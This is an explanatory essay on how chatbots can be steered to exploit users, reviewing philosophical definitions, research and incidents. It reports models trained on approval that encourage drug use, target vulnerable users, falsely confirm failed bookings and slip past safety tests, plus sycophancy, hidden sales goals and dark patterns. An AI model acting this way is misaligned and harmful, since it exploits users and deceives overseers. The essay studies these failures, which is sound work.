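# How commercial AI and political propaganda can exploit chatbot users, and how to measure it

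## What it means to exploit a user, and who can steer an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. An AI companion uses the same technology to play a friend, a partner or an invented character. The provider of either product is the company that offers it to the public and controls its training and instructions. Providers need income, and governments, parties and campaigners have reasons to care what a chatbot tells millions of people. Either interest can lead to replies that are not good for the user. For example, a shopping assistant may favour the product that pays a commission, or an assistant may repeat a claim that a propagandist planted on the web for it to find.

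Not all such influence is wrong, and the terms for the wrong kinds are hard to define. Philosophers developed most of the useful distinctions with salesmen, employers and guilt-tripping relatives in mind.

### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) begins with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, so late shifts bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because her aim is open and the team decides. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them. They have only one acceptable option left, but they know what is happening. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation differs from both because it is hidden influence on someone's decisions. It usually works through a weakness in the way people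 decide, and even a true statement can manipulate someone if it is made at the right moment.

Critics reply that much manipulation happens openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as cases where the target usually knows what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues answer that someone who notices a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so if she gives in, she has been coerced or has acted on a bad reason. But their definition fits chatbots poorly. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely teenager to stay online hides nothing, and most people would still call it manipulative. It is more useful here to define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess.

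The hidden-influence account also requires that somebody intends the influence to be hidden, and this requirement starts to look doubtful when applied to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tries out different notifications and screen layouts and keeps whichever ones raise a target figure, such as purchases or time on the platform. Suppose the notification "Your friends are wondering where you are" brings more people back than a plain version does, so the program keeps it. Nobody at the company meant to play on users' fear of being left out, and perhaps nobody there has even read the message. If an employee had chosen it for that purpose, most people would readily call it manipulation.

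*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts possible definitions of manipulation by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the score it receives in training. One example is a recommender, the software that picks posts for a social media feed. At step $x$ it shows a post to a user in some state of mind $s_x$ and receives a reward $r_x$, say for a click. If training maximises $r_x$ alone, the post's later effects on the user make no difference to the score. If training maximises the sum $r_x + r_{x+1} + r_{x+2} + \dots$, a post that leaves the user more predictable or more hooked raises the total, so changing the user's state of mind becomes a way to earn reward. A system with this incentive may still lack the data or the capacity to act on it.

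Intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that do something manipulative once by accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system has intent if one can understand it as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it is conscious. One way to look for intent is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

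Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware of this is a poor test, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself encourages them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that it is sometimes misleading.

Harm is hard to define. One proposal compares how a person fared with how they would have fared without the influence, but the second outcome has to be guessed. People's views also change anyway, often for the better. A rule against all deliberate influence would prohibit even a program designed to influence pupils by ordering maths exercises so that they learn faster. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation causes process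 harm by undercutting a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. It causes outcome harm only when the person's beliefs or behaviour shift against their own interest.

Of the four criteria, incentive is probably the most practical to examine first in a commercial product, because an outsider can often infer it from the business model and the provider can change it.

Exploitation differs from manipulation. To exploit someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), is to take unfair advantage of their vulnerability. In one of its examples, from John Locke, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. The merchant conceals nothing, and the captain is better off with the anchor than without it. Locke still thought the price unjust, because it took advantage of that particular buyer's desperation.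 So a user can gain from a chatbot and still be exploited by its provider, for instance when a companion comforts someone and the company sets the price according to how badly they need it. Manipulation can also occur without exploitation. Friends who covertly steer a drinker towards an evening of sobriety manipulate him, but they hardly exploit him.

### Why exploitability depends on the setting

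Exploitability is how easily a user in a given setting can be moved to serve another party's interest to the user's detriment. It depends as much on the setting as on the person. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off at the end of a shift, such as a note that they were $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but it played on the common urge to reach a goal once it is close, and it arrived just when a driver was deciding whether to stop.

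Trust is another such condition. Micklitz (2023) argues in *Digital and Financial Vulnerability in Payment Services* that a digital service gains power over people the longer they use it, because their trust grows along with the company's knowledge of them. Micklitz, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, that everyone is vulnerable online because of how digital markets are built. That seems right as a warning against looking for a special class of gullible people, but it is less help in deciding whom to protect first, since some people in some situations clearly run larger risks.

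Loneliness is the best-documented example. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) examines users' own accounts of compulsive chatbot use and finds that loneliness is a common factor among people attached to companion chatbots. The accounts can't show how common compulsive use is, because they come from people who already felt they had a problem. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) explains why the same reply can have opposite effects on different users. When a chatbot pushes back on something a user has said, one person can take it as a sensible reality check and trust the chatbot more, while an older, lonely person who is new to companion chatbots and 80 interactions into the relationship can take it as a cold rejection.

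Users are also vulnerable when they are in a hurry or can't check an answer. Someone who asks at midnight whether a drug is safe with their other tablets has little to check the reply against, however clever or careful they normally are. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) likewise treats physical, emotional, cognitive, autonomy and relational vulnerability as situations users are in, not as diagnoses of them.

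Researchers can also see exploitation where there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the writer Sarah Skwire accused two economists of seeing manipulation wherever poorer people bought things the economists thought foolish. An outsider's dislike of a choice is weak evidence that anyone exploited the person who made it.

### Four places to steer an assistant

A provider begins with a general language model trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. That model can continue a recipe or a racist tirade equally well. Four later stages determine how it behaves toward a user.

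The first is post-training, which turns the general model into an assistant with a particular behaviour. Typically the provider trains the model on example conversations, then has it produce many answers, collects judgements of them and adjusts the model so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. The score that training increases is called the reward signal. The provider has almost sole control over post-training, and the provider's owner can order changes. The people whose ratings contribute to the reward signal also have some influence, usually without knowing it. Changes made through post-training are slow and expensive, but they affect every conversation, and there is no written instruction for an outsider to read.

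The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and the user normally does not see, is much easier to change. It may set a tone, forbid a topic or name a product to recommend. Akbulut and colleagues gave the same model a covert goal through two different system prompts, one that also told it to use specific manipulative tactics and one that instead told it not to deceive. Providers write system prompts, and so do businesses that rent a provider's model for their own products. An advertiser can pay for a place in one. An owner or employee with access can rewrite one in minutes, as happened in May 2025 when an edit led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

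Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents to use in an answer. It lets people who have no dealings with the provider influence what the assistant says. The provider chooses the search engine and decides which sources to trust, but anyone can publish a page. A hotel chain can fill the web with flattering comparisons of its own hotels, and a foreign propaganda outlet can fill it with slanted news. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the model about what to answer.

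The last point of control is the interface, which includes everything around the chatbot's words, such as the order of products on the screen, whether ads are labeled "Sponsored", the notifications, and the steps for closing an account. The provider controls the interface and can sell space in it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* cites a companion app that showed users a message about "the love that we shared" when they were deleting their accounts. An app can show a screen like that without using a language model.

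Governments can influence all four points indirectly, through law, contracts or private pressure on a provider, and directly where the state runs the company. The user sees only the interface and the finished answer, so a slanted recommendation looks the same whether it came from training, a hidden instruction or a planted web page. This is a large part of why outside audits are hard.

### How chatbots earn money

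Language models are expensive to train and run, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that use has grown faster than revenue. This makes advertising attractive even to companies that once called it a "last resort". OpenAI has since brought ads to ChatGPT.

Subscriptions create the mildest conflict of interest. The customer pays a flat monthly fee, but every reply uses computing power that the provider pays for, so heavy use reduces profit in the short run. The provider needs subscribers to renew, which they can do because the assistant works well or because they have come to depend on it. A free version with tight limits also gives the provider a reason to make people want more just as they reach the limit.

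Advertising also rewards longer and more frequent conversations, because they create more chances to show an ad. Commissions on sales give the provider a stake in which product the user picks. This conflict of interest is more serious in a conversation than on a search page, because the same model gives the advice and presents the advertised product. On a search page, a reader can scroll past the sponsored links.

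Companion apps sell a relationship, commonly through subscriptions and paid extras such as voice calls or pictures. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes that a companion builds attachment through a lasting history with one user, which a rival app cannot copy. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an app where some users fell in love with a chatbot that was sometimes used to sell them services or collect their personal data. It also mentions another app, Flourish, that shows no such patterns, so they are not inevitable in this business.

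All three models lead providers to track engagement, meaning measured use such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Engagement is ambiguous evidence of exploitation, because a pupil who returns every evening to practise algebra and a man who cannot stop talking to a chatbot girlfriend may produce the same usage data. Relieving the man's loneliness can also meet a real need, even if that relief is what keeps him from stopping. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on a service, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how it has changed them. Comparing those answers with actual use is more informative than measuring use alone.

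### Reading the experiments

Most of the stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. With enough people, the groups then resemble each other in age, mood, politics and even traits that nobody measured. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), for example, had four groups of 100 to 103 people whose differences in age, sex and familiarity with AI were not significant, meaning no larger than chance would readily produce. If such groups behave differently afterwards, the version of the chatbot is the likely cause.

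The difference between two percentages can be given in percentage points or as a relative change. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those whose chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books. That is a rise of 38.8 percentage points, or about 173%, since the second figure is 2.7 times the first. Percentage points are harder to misread, because a rise of only two points, from 1% to 3%, is also a 200% increase.

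Opinion studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the SD is 25 points. A conversation that raises the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 SD, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above roughly 58% of it.

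## How training on user approval can produce manipulation

Providers can rarely measure whether an answer helped the user, but they can easily count thumbs-up ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that this feedback is free, whereas companies have to pay annotators, and that training on it suits a business that wants satisfied customers who come back. This makes it an obvious candidate for the reward signal in post-training. But people sometimes like answers that are bad for them, and training on approval makes those answers more likely too.

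### Approval and welfare

Let $r(u, a)$ be the approval that user $u$ gives to answer $a$, for instance the probability of a thumbs-up. Let $w(u, a)$ be how good that answer is for the user's welfare, including effects that appear months later. A trained model is in effect a rule $\pi$ that gives each user an answer $\pi(u)$. Training on approval searches for the rule with the highest average approval:

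$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\, r(u, \pi(u)) \,\big]$$

This expression does not include welfare, $w$. The omission does little damage as long as people prefer the answers that help them, which is probably true most of the time. For example, users give a thumbs-down to a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work. But training favours answers that score high on $r$ even when they score low on $w$.

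An invented example shows how this can lead to selective harm. Suppose a chatbot can give each user either an honest answer or a harmful one, such as encouragement to go back to gambling. Among 98% of users, average approval is 0.8 for honest answers and 0.2 for harmful ones. The other 2% badly want the encouragement, so their average approval is only 0.5 for honest answers and 0.9 for harmful ones.

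| What the model does | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.794 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Harmful only to the 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

The last figure is $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.9$. Harming everyone would sharply lower the approval score, but harming only the 2% scores 0.008 higher than honesty. Suppose that an honest answer is worth 1 unit of welfare to anyone and a harmful one is worth −10. Moving from honesty to targeting then lowers average welfare from 1 to 0.78, but a provider that tracks only approval would see a slight improvement.

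In this example, the size of the vulnerable group affects how much approval targeting gains, but whether it gains any depends mainly on whether the model can tell the groups apart. If it can't, it has to treat everyone alike, and with these numbers honesty gets more approval unless more than 60% of users are vulnerable. A rough clue would not be enough either, because the other users outnumber the vulnerable by 49 to 1. Each vulnerable user whom the model identifies adds 0.4 to total approval, and each other user whom it harms by mistake subtracts 0.6. So even a model that spots every vulnerable user gains from targeting only if it misjudges less than about 1.4% of the rest. That is a demanding standard, but people tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and memory features carry those details from one conversation to the next.

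### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested in simulation whether training would find such a strategy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with thousands of simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the answers from their point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those labels, then repeated the process with new conversations until approval stopped rising.

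In therapy-talk, one of the study's four settings, a user tells a life-coach chatbot about a problem, such as the temptation to take drugs, and approves of answers that support the temptation. The trained model came to encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical advice. In another setting, political-questions, the model guessed the user's politics from the wording of a question and came to agree with even the most extreme views.

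The other two settings produced less obvious behaviour. In booking-assistance, the chatbot tries to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York given the weather. Sometimes it asked for more details as if it had never tried to book.

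In action-advice, a user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This is closer to manipulation than the political flattery is, because the model earned higher ratings by changing what people did, whereas in therapy-talk and political-questions it mainly had to match what they already wanted.

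Before this training, the model almost never behaved harmfully in most of these settings, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers became common within a few rounds of training.

In the experiments so far, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Williams and colleagues then changed therapy-talk so that most users preferred good advice. They described the gameable users to the model as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. When only 2% were gameable, the trained model still encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This is the targeting strategy from the invented example. It also emerged when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so the model could use other differences to tell the groups apart. The absolute number of gameable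 users probably matters more than their share, because training needs enough examples to learn from, and 2% of a hundred million users is two million people.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models published tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely moved, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. The likely reason is that the test questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor and usually worry about an attacker planting one, but here it arose from ordinary feedback. An auditor who tests the model as randomly sampled users would mostly see how it treats the 98% who aren't gameable.

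Williams and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of mixing conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk fell only a little. The model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a provider relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

They also used a second language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in booking-assistance the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them, which the judge was less likely to catch. In therapy-talk, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful, apparently because it extrapolated from the borderline cases that were left. If so, filtering out harmful conversations isn't enough when slightly worse answers consistently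 earn slightly more approval.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misinterpreting facts about the user. This seems relevant to the question of intent raised by Carroll and colleagues, but it is weak evidence because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at an answer.

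### How far the result carries over

No real person took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because their result requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. That is a fair reply to doubts that such users exist, but it does not show that those users' ratings would reach the provider in a form clear enough to learn from.

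Meta's experience suggests that real feedback is messy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated aim of raising engagement. Meta built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, so Meta used them only to help choose training examples. Its main reward signal came from trained annotators who compared how engaging the answers were.

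The same project shows that a reward signal can diverge from users' real approval as well as from their welfare. Meta used a model to predict which answers users would prefer. In tests on user conversations, it rated one version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Yet when Meta gave that version to real users, one of its two engagement measures hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on an imperfect prediction, and afterwards aimed to keep the rate below 65%. That limit doesn't protect users when what they like is bad for them, because it only guards against misjudging what they like.

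A model trained on ratings from paid annotators usually has no information about who will judge its answer, which makes it harder to target individuals. But it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with real people, in which training on human judgements led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

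Williams and colleagues repeated some of their tests on Google's newer Gemma-2 models, the largest about three times the size of Llama-3-8B, and harmful behaviour rose there too. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) ran a broader check in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the four settings, made half of the simulated users in each gameable, and trained 11 models with a different algorithm. For each model, they measured how much more harmful its answers were to gameable users than to the others.

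Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy-talk but more in action-advice and political-questions. The rank correlation between model size and exploitation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.84 in therapy-talk, +0.81 in action-advice and +0.72 in political-questions. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the reversal to two features. Being told that they were therapy chatbots seems to have made the larger models more cautious. The larger models were also better at detecting and exploiting vulnerability that showed only in a user's validation-seeking tone. This second finding is a reason to be wary of assuming that more capable models will be safer here.

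Safety training provided some protection. Two mid-sized models without it exploited gameable users in therapy-talk about as much as the smallest chatbots did. This is partly because the algorithm compares a few answers to the same message, so a model that hardly ever produces a harmful answer will rarely be rewarded for one. Williams and colleagues' method instead selects extreme cases from a large batch of conversations, so it can find and reinforce even a rare harmful answer.

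Eshuijs and colleagues also compared their results with seven existing safety benchmarks. Only a sycophancy benchmark helped much in predicting exploitation, and only where exploitation depended on guessing what the user wanted to hear. The study is a useful replication, but they tested only fairly small models from older families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so it provides little evidence about today's leading systems.

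More recent evidence suggests that models can exploit a user's weakness when given a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them current, as customer-service assistants with hidden sales goals. In one case, a customer who said money was extremely tight had to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund, and an assistant told to promote the voucher cited her tight finances as the reason to take it. Twelve of the models used disclosed distress or money trouble in this way. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. Customers who said they didn't understand such things were, if anything, exploited slightly less than those who said they did. Because the goals came from instructions, the study can't show that training on approval would produce the same behaviour, but it suggests that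 many newer models can act on the cues that targeting requires.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

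OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so the numbers here are invented to show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on the thumbs-up signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up signal has a quarter of the total weight, the candid answer wins by 0.675 to 0.6. At half the weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs-up signal has more than 40% of the weight. A team can therefore train a model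 to flatter people without intending to, even if each signal looks sensible when the team tests it alone.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

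Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their report, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (2025), describes how the company chose among several candidates for the update. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the answers of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees recalled a Slack channel set up to discuss the problem. The daily or weekly rate of return had become an important measure by then, and OpenAI chose HH for its performance figures despite the objections.

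This account is compatible with OpenAI's but differs in emphasis. OpenAI described a failure to detect sycophancy, while the newspaper reported that a team detected it and was overruled, partly because of a measure of engagement. The accounts also differ slightly on the cause. OpenAI wrote that several changes may have contributed, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked.

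The public noticed within days. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and on Monday started restoring a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. The restored version also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the newspaper, these included the one OpenAI had just restored. Sycophancy was common in the conversations of people who came to harm that spring and summer, as the next section describes.

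The episode confirms half of the theory, since a real provider gave more weight to users' approval and its model became more flattering. It does not show that the model singled out vulnerable people. The flattery came to light quickly because it reached everyone, including sceptics who were testing the model with jokes. If it had appeared only in conversations with lonely or delusional users, the A/B test would have looked just as good and far fewer people could have complained.

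### What sycophancy does to users

Flattery can annoy people without harming them, so its effects on them matter. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. A fuller version, published under the same title in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), added a third experiment and included 2,405 people in all.

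Before studying people, the researchers measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers did so 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The main result is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. That figure is the average of 48%, 51% and 47%, so it is probably best read as a gap in percentage points. The 2025 version of the paper reported 50%.

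In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the Reddit community had judged them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

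People who received the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received the critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic ones.

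Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no difference to that effect either. None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured clearly protected people from it. For everyday flattery, the susceptible group may therefore be most of the population rather than a vulnerable 2%, although the harm to each person is usually much smaller than in the therapy simulations.

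Participants preferred the replies that worsened their judgement. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. So the same replies raised approval and very probably lowered welfare. Participants often described sycophantic replies as fair or objective when the chatbot had merely repeated their own view, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is one reason people don't notice the sycophancy.

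The comparison had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore show how much responses differed between endorsement and criticism, but not how much of that difference is due to endorsement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The main outcomes were intentions stated immediately after a short exchange, and all participants lived in the United States. The results don't establish that months of use damage friendships, but they make that worth testing.

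The models in this study are no longer current. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for families, found it better at detecting mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. These findings are encouraging, but they don't come from the test that produced the 49% figure. That figure applies to the GPT-4o generation and may be too high for the models people use now.

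### Whether long-term satisfaction is a better target

OpenAI first responded to the April episode by saying it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", to train the model explicitly against sycophancy, and to let users choose among several personalities. In a later account, it promised that behavioural problems could block a release even when the A/B tests looked good, and that tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.

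Collecting ratings later does address a real flaw in relying on immediate ones. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad business venture may be delighted today but furious in a year, and a rating collected then would count against the flattery. Similarly, a rating collected after the user reached the airport would count against the false flight confirmations in the booking simulation.

It helps much less when the user stays satisfied because they have become dependent. OpenAI says in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for. It also counts daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that the product is useful. They often are, but HH had the better rate of daily return, so this measure favoured the update that OpenAI had to withdraw. The participants in the live chats also said they were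 more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or unhappy people may have turned to the chatbot more.

The retirement of GPT-4o suggests how strong such attachment can be. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people and reported that users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold by comparison. These users would presumably have rated GPT-4o highly in a satisfaction survey. Some may well have been better off with it, but their ratings could not be used to distinguish them from users the model was harming.

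In theory, training directly on long-term satisfaction could also give a chatbot the incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe in recommenders, in this case to make users more reliant on it. In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps and did not see much more harmful behaviour than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is only slightly reassuring. This incentive is less of a worry if a provider uses long-term satisfaction to decide which model to release and keeps it out of the reward signal, although repeatedly selecting the model that people return to most would push in the same direction.

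A provider that replaced user feedback with automated judges would lose information about what its model got wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared corrected answers that a model wrote with and without access to users' feedback. The answers written with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently failed to recognise the better answer. Complaints about a specific fault are probably safer to train on than general praise, since a user who points out an error is seldom asking for flattery.

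Commercial pressure makes it harder for a company to keep a model that flatters users less. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

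## How chatbots keep people talking

Besides retraining a model to get more people to return each day, a provider can build features that prolong conversations or reward people for coming back. Designers call a feature a dark pattern if it deceives or manipulates people against their own interests. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that could apply to chatbots. The report, written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington, groups them under personal data, misleading information, lost autonomy, false emotional connection and pressure to pay.

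Joshi and colleagues started with patterns that other researchers had documented on websites, in games and on social media, kept those that could carry over to chatbots, and looked for examples in current products. The list therefore covers what providers could do and, in many cases, what at least one product has done, but not how often users encounter each pattern. It also includes patterns that nobody intended, since a model can produce a manipulative sentence that no designer wrote. Including these is reasonable from the user's point of view, but it makes the list a poor guide to who is to blame.

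### Hooks, rewards and claimed feelings

ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a question or a suggested next step. Joshi and colleagues compare this to infinite scrolling on social media, where the page never ends. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list is usually just helpful, but teasers are more suspect. In one example, ChatGPT mentioned something without revealing it and added, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". If that information was part of what the user had asked for, leaving it out only makes the conversation longer.

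Even a feature meant to shorten sessions can prolong them. After a long session, ChatGPT sometimes shows a pop-up suggesting a break. Joshi and colleagues point out that the option to "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the alternative is small text that reads "This was helpful" and doesn't make clear that it leads out of the conversation. OpenAI has a safety reason to want these breaks to work, because it acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, 404 Media reports in *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*.

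Unpredictable rewards also keep people going. Any pull of a slot machine might pay out, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Chatbot replies already vary because the model generates text partly at random, and someone who found one reply moving may keep writing in the hope of another. A provider could increase this randomness to raise engagement, but Joshi and colleagues name no provider that does.

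Fixed rewards are easier to document. Replika, a popular companion app, rewards users for logging in every day for a week. They can spend the rewards on clothes for the companion, furniture for its room or changes to its personality. Joshi and colleagues also cite a case in which Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user couldn't view without a paid upgrade.

Companion apps also present their chatbots as having feelings and lives of their own. A companion may say what it liked about a film it "watched". Replika advertises "a companion that truly cares" on its welcome screen. Kindroid created social media accounts for its companions, and paying users can post there on a companion's behalf. Some users want this make-believe, and Joshi and colleagues object mainly to making it the default.

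Knowing that the feelings are simulated seems to offer little protection. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if neglected. Owners knew it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. Luria told Karpas that almost all chatbot users know they are talking to software, but that this doesn't change how their brains respond. Cheng and colleagues found much the same with flattery.

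Memory makes a chatbot more useful, because users don't have to explain their circumstances each time. It can also supply material for emotional appeals. For example, a companion chatbot could mention a user's past loneliness as a conversation winds down, or repeat the kind of appeal that worked on them before. Joshi and colleagues list such personalised manipulation as a risk but say they have no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments. Training experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to do this without anyone at the company planning it.

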